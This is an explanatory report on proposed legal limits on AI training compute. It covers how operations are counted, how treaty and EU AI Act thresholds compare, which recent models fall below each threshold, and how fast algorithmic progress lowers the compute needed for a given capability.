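# How capable general-purpose AI assistants could become under fixed limits on training compute

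## Training compute and the ceilings that have been proposed

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that take requests in ordinary language and carry out a wide range of tasks, including answering questions, drafting and translating text, and writing code. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Building such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call the total its training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

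Some proposals for governing AI would put a legal limit on that total. Under a compute ceiling, or cap, nobody could train a model with more than, say, 10^24 operations. Supporters of a ceiling mostly want to prevent the creation of systems that could escape human control. They want to limit compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Better algorithms, better data and imitation of stronger models can all yield a better assistant from the same number of operations. How capable an assistant could become under a fixed ceiling therefore depends on how much these methods can improve it, and on which operations the ceiling's drafters decide to count.

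### How an assistant is made

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the network a vast body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text and does not reliably do what someone asks.

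Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. After that, the weights stay fixed and people start using the assistant. Every answer also uses computation, called inference compute, and a model that reasons at length before it replies uses far more of it. Ceilings on training compute do not limit inference compute.

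### Estimating the number of operations

For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network processes the token, and each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the algorithm works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about four.

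"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. These models divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore counts only the connections in the active experts.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, shows the difference between counting all of a model's weights and counting only the active ones. DeepSeek reported 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate uses only the active weights, so it is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make it eighteen times larger, near 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a 10^25 limit.

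Where a developer publishes no token count, compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain worked examples of both methods. In one, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at half the peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. When neither the data nor the hardware is public, as with many commercial models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so estimates for closed models should be treated as uncertain by at least that much.

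Researchers usually measure the benefit of more training compute by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase lowers it by about the same proportion. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this by fitting the loss as the sum of a floor that no amount of training removes, a term that shrinks with the number of parameters N (roughly as N^-0.34), and a term that shrinks with the number of training tokens D (roughly as D^-0.28). With compute fixed, a larger model can learn more from its text but has to train on less of it, so there is a best way to divide the compute between parameters and tokens. A model at this division is called "compute-optimal", which in that study meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters and tokens then each grow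 with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute removes roughly 30 per cent of the loss above the floor.

With 20 tokens per parameter the formula becomes C = 120 × N². A ceiling of 10^23 would allow a compute-optimal network of about 29 billion parameters, 10^24 one of about 91 billion, and 10^25 one of about 290 billion. A ceiling limits the product of network size and training data, so developers can trade one for the other. In practice they often train a smaller network on much more data, since a smaller network costs less to run. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. An extreme case among the European Commission's examples is a model of 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal network more than fifty times its size.

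### Where the lines would fall

The most detailed ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, to end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three thresholds:

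- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer's government must report the run in advance, with all code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the coalition's technical body may grant for things like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

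Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 mostly out of caution. They say that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They set it slightly below the training compute of the open models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 3 × 10^24, which agrees with the estimate above. The gap is also meant as a buffer against better algorithms. They would rather limit what models can do, but they use compute because it is measurable. They justify 10^22 on the grounds that models of that size have so far looked harmless to them and that a hobbyist would not reach it by accident.

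The draft would also require any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

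The same arithmetic shows why the ceiling has to be so low. A thousand chips would reach 10^24 in about twelve days, and ten thousand in little more than a day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement schemes, concludes that satellites reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and may fail below that. It cites an automated classifier that found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is roughly that size, and missed all four smaller ones. A forbidden run of a few times 10^24 could therefore take place in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

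*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP before MIRI chose the same figure. It also proposed a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. The parties would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above that threshold, so running GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal.

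The case for listing a ban at 10^25 is weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a strict limit of 10^25 to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), whose *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use controls on chips to block training runs above a critical threshold. The attribution carries some weight because Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. But Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling from regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. They also propose that an expert panel regularly revise any threshold.

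Two other 2025 proposals in the same comparison are far looser. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training only above 10^27 and require licences from 10^25. The threshold for Miotti's proposed ban thus rose a thousandfold in two years.

| Proposal or law | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Supervision or duties above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 | 10^21 |
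| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | no ban | 10^25 |

MIRI proposes 10^23 as a limit on post-training, and a 10^24 limit might be lowered to 10^23 after a few revisions. No proposal in the table would forbid all training above 10^23.

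The European Union's AI Act allows training above 10^25 FLOP, but it presumes that a model trained with more than that has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties no longer apply if the provider convinces the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also impose them on a model below the threshold. Fines for breaches can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold, the largest being xAI's Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines also use a figure of 10^23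 FLOP, but only as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

This difference in purpose helps explain why draft international agreements tend to set lower thresholds than legislation does, a pattern that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out. A threshold that only adds paperwork for the largest developers can rise with the compute used at the frontier, but one meant to stop the frontier from advancing has to be set below that level.

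### What goes into the count

Two ceilings with the same number can differ greatly in strictness, depending on which operations count toward the total. There is no settled convention, and even whether to count post-training and use is disputed. Miotti's treaty refers only to the compute "required to develop" a system. The MIRI draft and the Commission's guidelines are more explicit, but they differ on several points. Comparing them is slightly unfair to both, since the Commission was defining when duties begin, in guidelines that do not bind courts, and MIRI's text is an example for negotiators to work from.

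The proposed ceilings apply to different units. Scher and colleagues limit the training run, which they define as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore counts as a separate run with its own limit. Read literally, this would allow a new model 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 10^23 of post-training. The definitions do not settle whether several successive post-training runs would count as one. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, because each needs their approval, but smaller runs need none.

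The European Commission instead counts all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, from the start of the large pre-training run through all later development by the same provider, including after release. Providers therefore gain little by splitting a run into pieces.

The post-training limit is tighter than it may look. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training, mainly reinforcement learning to make it reason at length. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3 × 10^24. Both figures are rounded, so the difference is very rough, but it suggests that the extra training alone used well over 10^23 FLOP.

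The definitions also differ on failed and exploratory runs. Before a large run, developers usually train many trial models to find settings that work. The MIRI definition of a training run counts these trials, since it includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". The Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training and data generation experiments whose results are thrown away. It also excludes evaluation and safety testing. Under the Commission's rule, a laboratory could use 10^26 FLOP searching for a good training method and report 10^24 for the resulting model.

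The Commission is stricter than MIRI about synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If the data are not publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate them, including those for rejected samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. MIRI's threshold clauses do not mention this compute.

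Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly reduce how much training a ceiling allows. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 operations per active parameter of the generating model, while training on it takes 6 per active parameter of the model being trained. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters learns only from text written by another model of the same size, and the developer keeps one sample in ten. Each training token then takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from. A ceiling of 10^24 operations allows about 1 trillion training tokens if generation counts and about 4.5 trillion if it does not. The Commission also leaves a gap. It does not require developers to count synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

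When one model generates training data for another, neither text counts the compute used to train the first toward the second's total. The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train parent models in distillation, the practice of training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It also excludes auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The MIRI clauses don't address this. A student trained at 10^24 on the outputs of a 10^26 teacher therefore counts as a 10^24 model, plus the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if the Commission's rule applies. However, the MIRI agreement would allow runs above 10^22 to use only techniques on an approved list. Data generation is among the methods it covers, so the coalition's technical body could keep the practice off the list.

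An operation has no single definition. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and accepts estimates within 30 per cent. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The texts may differ most in how they treat models that already exist. The Commission requires a provider that builds on existing weights to include the compute used to produce them, and applies a separate test when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the MIRI draft, any further training of a model from before the agreement is post-training, limited to 10^23 FLOP, and the original compute does not count. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because many such models are openly available and nobody could recall them.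 By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using all of them, and could add up to 10^23 FLOP of new training to any whose weights they held. The best assistants in lawful use would therefore already be above a 10^24 ceiling on the day it took effect.

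## What has been trained below 10^25, 10^24 and 10^23 operations

By the spring of 2026, several assistants trained with fewer than 10^25 operations had come close to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, on standard benchmarks. Most are open models, whose weights anyone can download. Below 10^24, one recent model appears to score nearly as high, but this depends on an estimate of its compute, and the next best model is far behind. Below 10^23, the best assistant with a benchmark score dates from April 2024 and is about as capable as the ChatGPT of 2023.

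These comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5 scores 150. At the end of May 2026 the highest score was 159, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and stronger closed models have come out since. The scores have wide margins of error, so a difference of two or three points means little. For example, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 148, with an interval from 145 to 155.

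The table shows leading models below each compute limit, with four larger ones for comparison. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, except for the two with an asterisk, which come from the formula C = 6 × N × D.

| Training compute | Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
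| | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Below 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 * | 146.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
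| Below 10^24 | Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | February 2026 | about 6.5 × 10^23 * | 144.9 |
| | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.2 |
| | Phi-3-small (Microsoft) | April 2024 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 121.3 |
| Below 10^23 | Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | April 2024 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 116.6 |
| | Phi-2 (Microsoft) | December 2023 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 107.2 |

Compute explains little of the difference between models from different years. Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates released in September 2023, took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scores 35 points lower. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later, and the two score within a point of each other.

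### Below 10^25

The best model under this line in May 2026 was probably better than the table shows. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, but Epoch AI gives no compute figure for either. If Moonshot made K2.6 by training K2.5 further, as the numbering suggests, the total would have crossed the line only if the extra training took more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a newsletter article on Chinese models. That comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Z.ai could have used about 3 × 10^24 more to produce GLM-5.1 without crossing the line.

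DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is almost exactly at the 10^25 limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That leaves 3 × 10^23 operations for post-training. In reinforcement learning, generating a token and learning from it take about 8 operations per active parameter, so about 760 billion tokens would use up the remainder, a little over 2 per cent of the number used in pre-training.

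In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent work (tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools), then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If all of this training counts, V4-Pro probably used slightly more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's exclusion for teacher models might leave out the specialists' own training and keep the total below that.

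Other leading open models of late 2026 are also near the line:

- **GLM-5.3** has about 40 billion active parameters, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today September 1 2026* (2026). It would reach 10^25 at about 42 trillion tokens, so it is probably under.
- **Mistral Large 4** and Tencent's **Hy4 preview** each have 49 billion, and would reach 10^25 at about 34 trillion tokens. Either could be on one side or the other, since DeepSeek used 33 trillion for a model with the same number of active parameters.
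- **Kimi K3**, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is very probably over. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's paper, gives it 104.2 billion active parameters. It would pass 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens, roughly half of what DeepSeek used.

K3 was the strongest open model at its release. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* reported that Moonshot placed it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of every other model Moonshot tested, including GPT-5.5. The essay *On Kimi K3*, however, says that K3's benchmark results overstate its practical performance and that an unofficial ECI estimate puts it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

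Moonshot's reason for building a larger model is directly relevant to a limit on training compute. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open developers had spent two years improving what happens after pre-training while most of their models stayed near a trillion total parameters. Moonshot expected that if this continued, open models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot has an interest in justifying its own product, but it did pay for the extra pre-training, which suggests that it thought the gains available without it were running out.

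Models trained with about 10^25 operations or fewer can handle long coding and office tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro can work with up to a million tokens of text at once, enough for a large body of code or documents. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of agent work, it did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from autumn 2025. On reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek puts it three to six months behind the best closed models.

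An independent test of GLM-5.3 had a more worrying result. When developers fix a security flaw in a web browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A 10^25 ceiling would probably have allowed GLM-5.3's training, so it would not have prevented this capability.

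V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, has 13 billion active parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, well below 10^25. DeepSeek reports that it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to reason at length. It is weaker than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

### Below 10^24

Many models that people think of as small took more than 10^24 operations to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.8 × 10^24, and Qwen3-32B took 7.1 × 10^24. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 2.3 × 10^24. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B took 1.2 × 10^24, though its score is only 115.5. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, from April 2026, would pass 10^24 after training on about 5.4 trillion tokens. Gemma 3's operation count implies that Google trained it on about 14 trillion.

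Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1 times a year from 2022. By August 2025, recent models were trained on about twenty times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. This keeps running costs low, and at present no law gives developers a reason to use less training compute. Under a ceiling of 10^24 operations they would divide their compute differently between model size and training text, so the scores of today's small models are a poor guide to the best that could be done under that limit.

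Among models with a published compute estimate below 10^24 operations, Phi-4 has the highest score, at 131.2. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scores slightly lower, at about 129. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text written by stronger models, which can raise benchmark scores more than usefulness.

Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 Flash a score of 144.9, nearly 14 points above Phi-4, but no compute figure. The model is the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Its predecessor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had 3 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI's figure of 6.5 × 10^23 operations for that model implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba used the same amount of text again, pre-training the new model also took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^24 would take about 55 trillion tokens, well above the known counts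 for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and the older Qwen.

That leaves about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training, enough for about 15 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a fair margin without putting the model over the overall limit. However, MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would allow only about 4 trillion tokens for a network of this size.

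If the estimate is right, Qwen 3.5 Flash was trained with under 10^24 operations and reached the score of Claude Opus 4.1 (144.7), Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. There are good reasons to doubt that the two are equally useful. The interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash's score runs from 141 to 151, and a small model that has learned from a larger one's answers can do better on familiar kinds of question than on new work. In DeepSeek's comparison of its own two models, V4-Flash, which has four times as many active parameters as Qwen 3.5 Flash, falls behind the larger model in factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. The loss is likely to be greater for a model with only 3 billion active parameters, like Qwen 3.5 Flash.

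OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b makes Qwen's high score more believable. It was trained with 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and can search the web, run code and call other software. Epoch AI gives it no ECI, but OpenAI described its benchmark results as similar to those of o3-mini, which has an ECI of 141.6. Two developers thus seem to have reached about 140 or more at this scale, compared with 113 for Llama 2-70B, which was trained with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023.

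### Below 10^23

Phi-3-mini, the highest-scoring model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, has 3.8 billion parameters. It scores 116.6, within the range of 113 to 118 for versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. An assistant of this kind can summarise a page, draft an email and write a short program, but it makes frequent mistakes on tasks that need several steps and can't be relied on to complete a software project alone.

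Phi-3-mini's record is more than two years old, and it predates the post-training methods that have improved larger models most. Epoch AI's table has no score for any recent model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, because recent small models use more. Even the Commission's example of a network with 600 million parameters would exceed that limit. Phi-3-mini's score is therefore best read as a minimum for what is possible below 10^23 operations.

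A rough calculation suggests considerable room above it. Under a 10^23 ceiling, a network with Qwen 3.5 Flash's 3 billion active parameters could be trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens if its developer kept almost no compute for post-training. That is less than a sixth of the 36 trillion in the earlier estimate, but still about 160 tokens for each of the model's 35 billion weights, or eight times what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for networks in which every weight is active. Without training such a model, it is hard to say how much capability it would lose.

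### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 scores 12 points above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months earlier, and used roughly a sixth of the training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they made reinforcement learning much more productive by training models to reason at length before answering. Post-training still used so little compute at that point that tripling it added little to the total, and it improved the model at least as much as tripling pre-training would have. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training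 compute, though this figure is rough and varies by benchmark. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million under the older approach.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Developers need a large supply of good training tasks and many experiments to make a new post-training method work, and each experiment uses more compute on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 for almost two years.

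A large improvement therefore came from a part of training that had used about 1 per cent of the total compute, so it would have fitted under almost any limit. It was also partly a one-time gain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. In September 2025 it reasoned that such growth could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon account for most of the compute, and it therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute again. A developer already at a compute limit cannot increase the total, so once post-training has grown large, any more of it means less pre-training.

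### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI labels its compute figures as confident, likely or speculative, and gives no figure for most of the strongest models. Its figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and so is the comparison with GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Figures for open models are usually better because developers publish parameter and token counts, but estimates of a model's size can still differ. The LessWrong version of *On Kimi K3* includes an estimate of 65 billion active parameters, compared with the 104.2 billion attributed to Moonshot's own report.

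A more systematic problem is that many figures leave out post-training. Epoch AI's 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash are exactly what the formula gives for pre-training alone. Its figures for Moonshot's K2 series seem to include later training, since they rise from 3.0 × 10^24 for the first version to 5.8 × 10^24 for K2.5. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is about 2 × 10^23 higher than its figure for V3, whereas the rounded figures from Scher and colleagues for the two models differ by about 10^24.

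The figures exclude experiments done before the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once these experiments are counted, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The figures also exclude the compute used to train any larger model that wrote text for a smaller one to learn from.

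These omissions matter most for models just under a threshold. If the true figures were twice the estimates, Kimi K2.5, Phi-4, Phi-3-mini and probably Qwen 3.5 Flash would move up a category. DeepSeek-V3.2 would stay comfortably under 10^25. The finding that this limit allows a score of about 146 is therefore fairly secure, but the high score under 10^24 is less so.

### The distance to the frontier

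From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones, about the difference in points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculated the time gap by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than it. This test is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they come out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the benchmark data. If an open model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

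The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the leading open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

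A ceiling would not necessarily produce the same gap. The gap could be smaller, because some small closed models may also be under 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, for example, scores 146.2, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute. The gap could also be larger, because open developers can learn from the outputs of closed models trained with far more compute, and under a worldwide ceiling nobody would be training new ones.

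Models that run on personal computers also catch up quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores about the same as the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available in March 2025, eleven months earlier. Its open version takes up about 17.5 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

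A graphics card's memory limits how many weights a model can have, while a ceiling limits the compute used to train them, so a model can meet one limit without meeting the other. Qwen3-32B fits on the same card but took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a third of that, but its 284 billion weights are far too many for any consumer card.

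## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 27 months after Falcon-180B and scored 35 ECI points higher, with about the same number of training operations. Researchers usually express such gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. They call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. Published estimates range from about 3× to about 60× a year.

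### Catch-up and frontier progress

Researchers disagree partly because they measure two different things. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best capability a given amount of compute can produce without a stronger model to copy.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress means estimating, for example, how good a model someone could have trained in 2022 with the compute of 2025. Researchers do this by training small models with old methods and extrapolating, or by fitting a statistical model to existing systems.

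Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, distinguishes catch-up from frontier algorithmic progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He says catch-up may be faster because, once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on text it has written, know that the capability is achievable, and may find out how the first developer achieved it. But if returns to extra compute diminish rapidly at the frontier, a better algorithm there could replace a lot of compute, and frontier progress would look fast. Scher is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

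Under a ceiling, the catch-up rate would matter first and the rate of frontier progress later. Suppose a worldwide limit of 10^24 operations took effect and people kept using the stronger models that already existed, as MIRI's draft would allow. Developers could learn from those models and approach them at the catch-up rate. After matching them, developers would have no stronger models to learn from, so only frontier progress could raise the best capability further. Anson Ho makes a similar point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but it cannot produce higher ones with 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up rates come from a period in which the largest developers kept using more compute, so they provide little evidence of how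 far assistants could eventually improve once that growth stopped.

Both rates leave out the engineering that keeps chips busy during training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on what should count as algorithmic progress, points out that this takes a lot of work as chips get faster and developers split the training across more of them. This work appears in the statistics as growth in compute. It would not help a developer at a compute ceiling, because the ceiling is on operations performed, not hours of chip time.

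### The historical rate for pre-training

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that the pre-training compute language models needed for a given performance fell about 3× a year from 2012 to 2023, halving roughly every seven and a half months. The study covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length.

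Even this figure is uncertain. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent interval from 1.5× to 64×. Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, but it made little difference. Ho takes Whitfill's second criticism more seriously. In one of his papers, Ho modelled progress as depending only on time, which implies that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Some laboratories clearly have better algorithms and data than others, and Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

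### Epoch AI's estimate from families of models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (2025), estimated a rate for more recent models. The paper introduced the method behind the ECI and combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The two models are 24 points apart on the published ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale is worth roughly 23 ECI points.

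They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

In this formula, C is the capability score (not compute, as in the earlier formula) and F is the training compute in FLOP. k is how much C gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If developers improve their methods, b goes up, and they can reach the same C with a smaller F.

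Ho and colleagues estimated k first. Across the whole field, later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers therefore compared models within families that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same recipe, so that differences in score came mainly from compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The estimates of k were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. With this value, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points.

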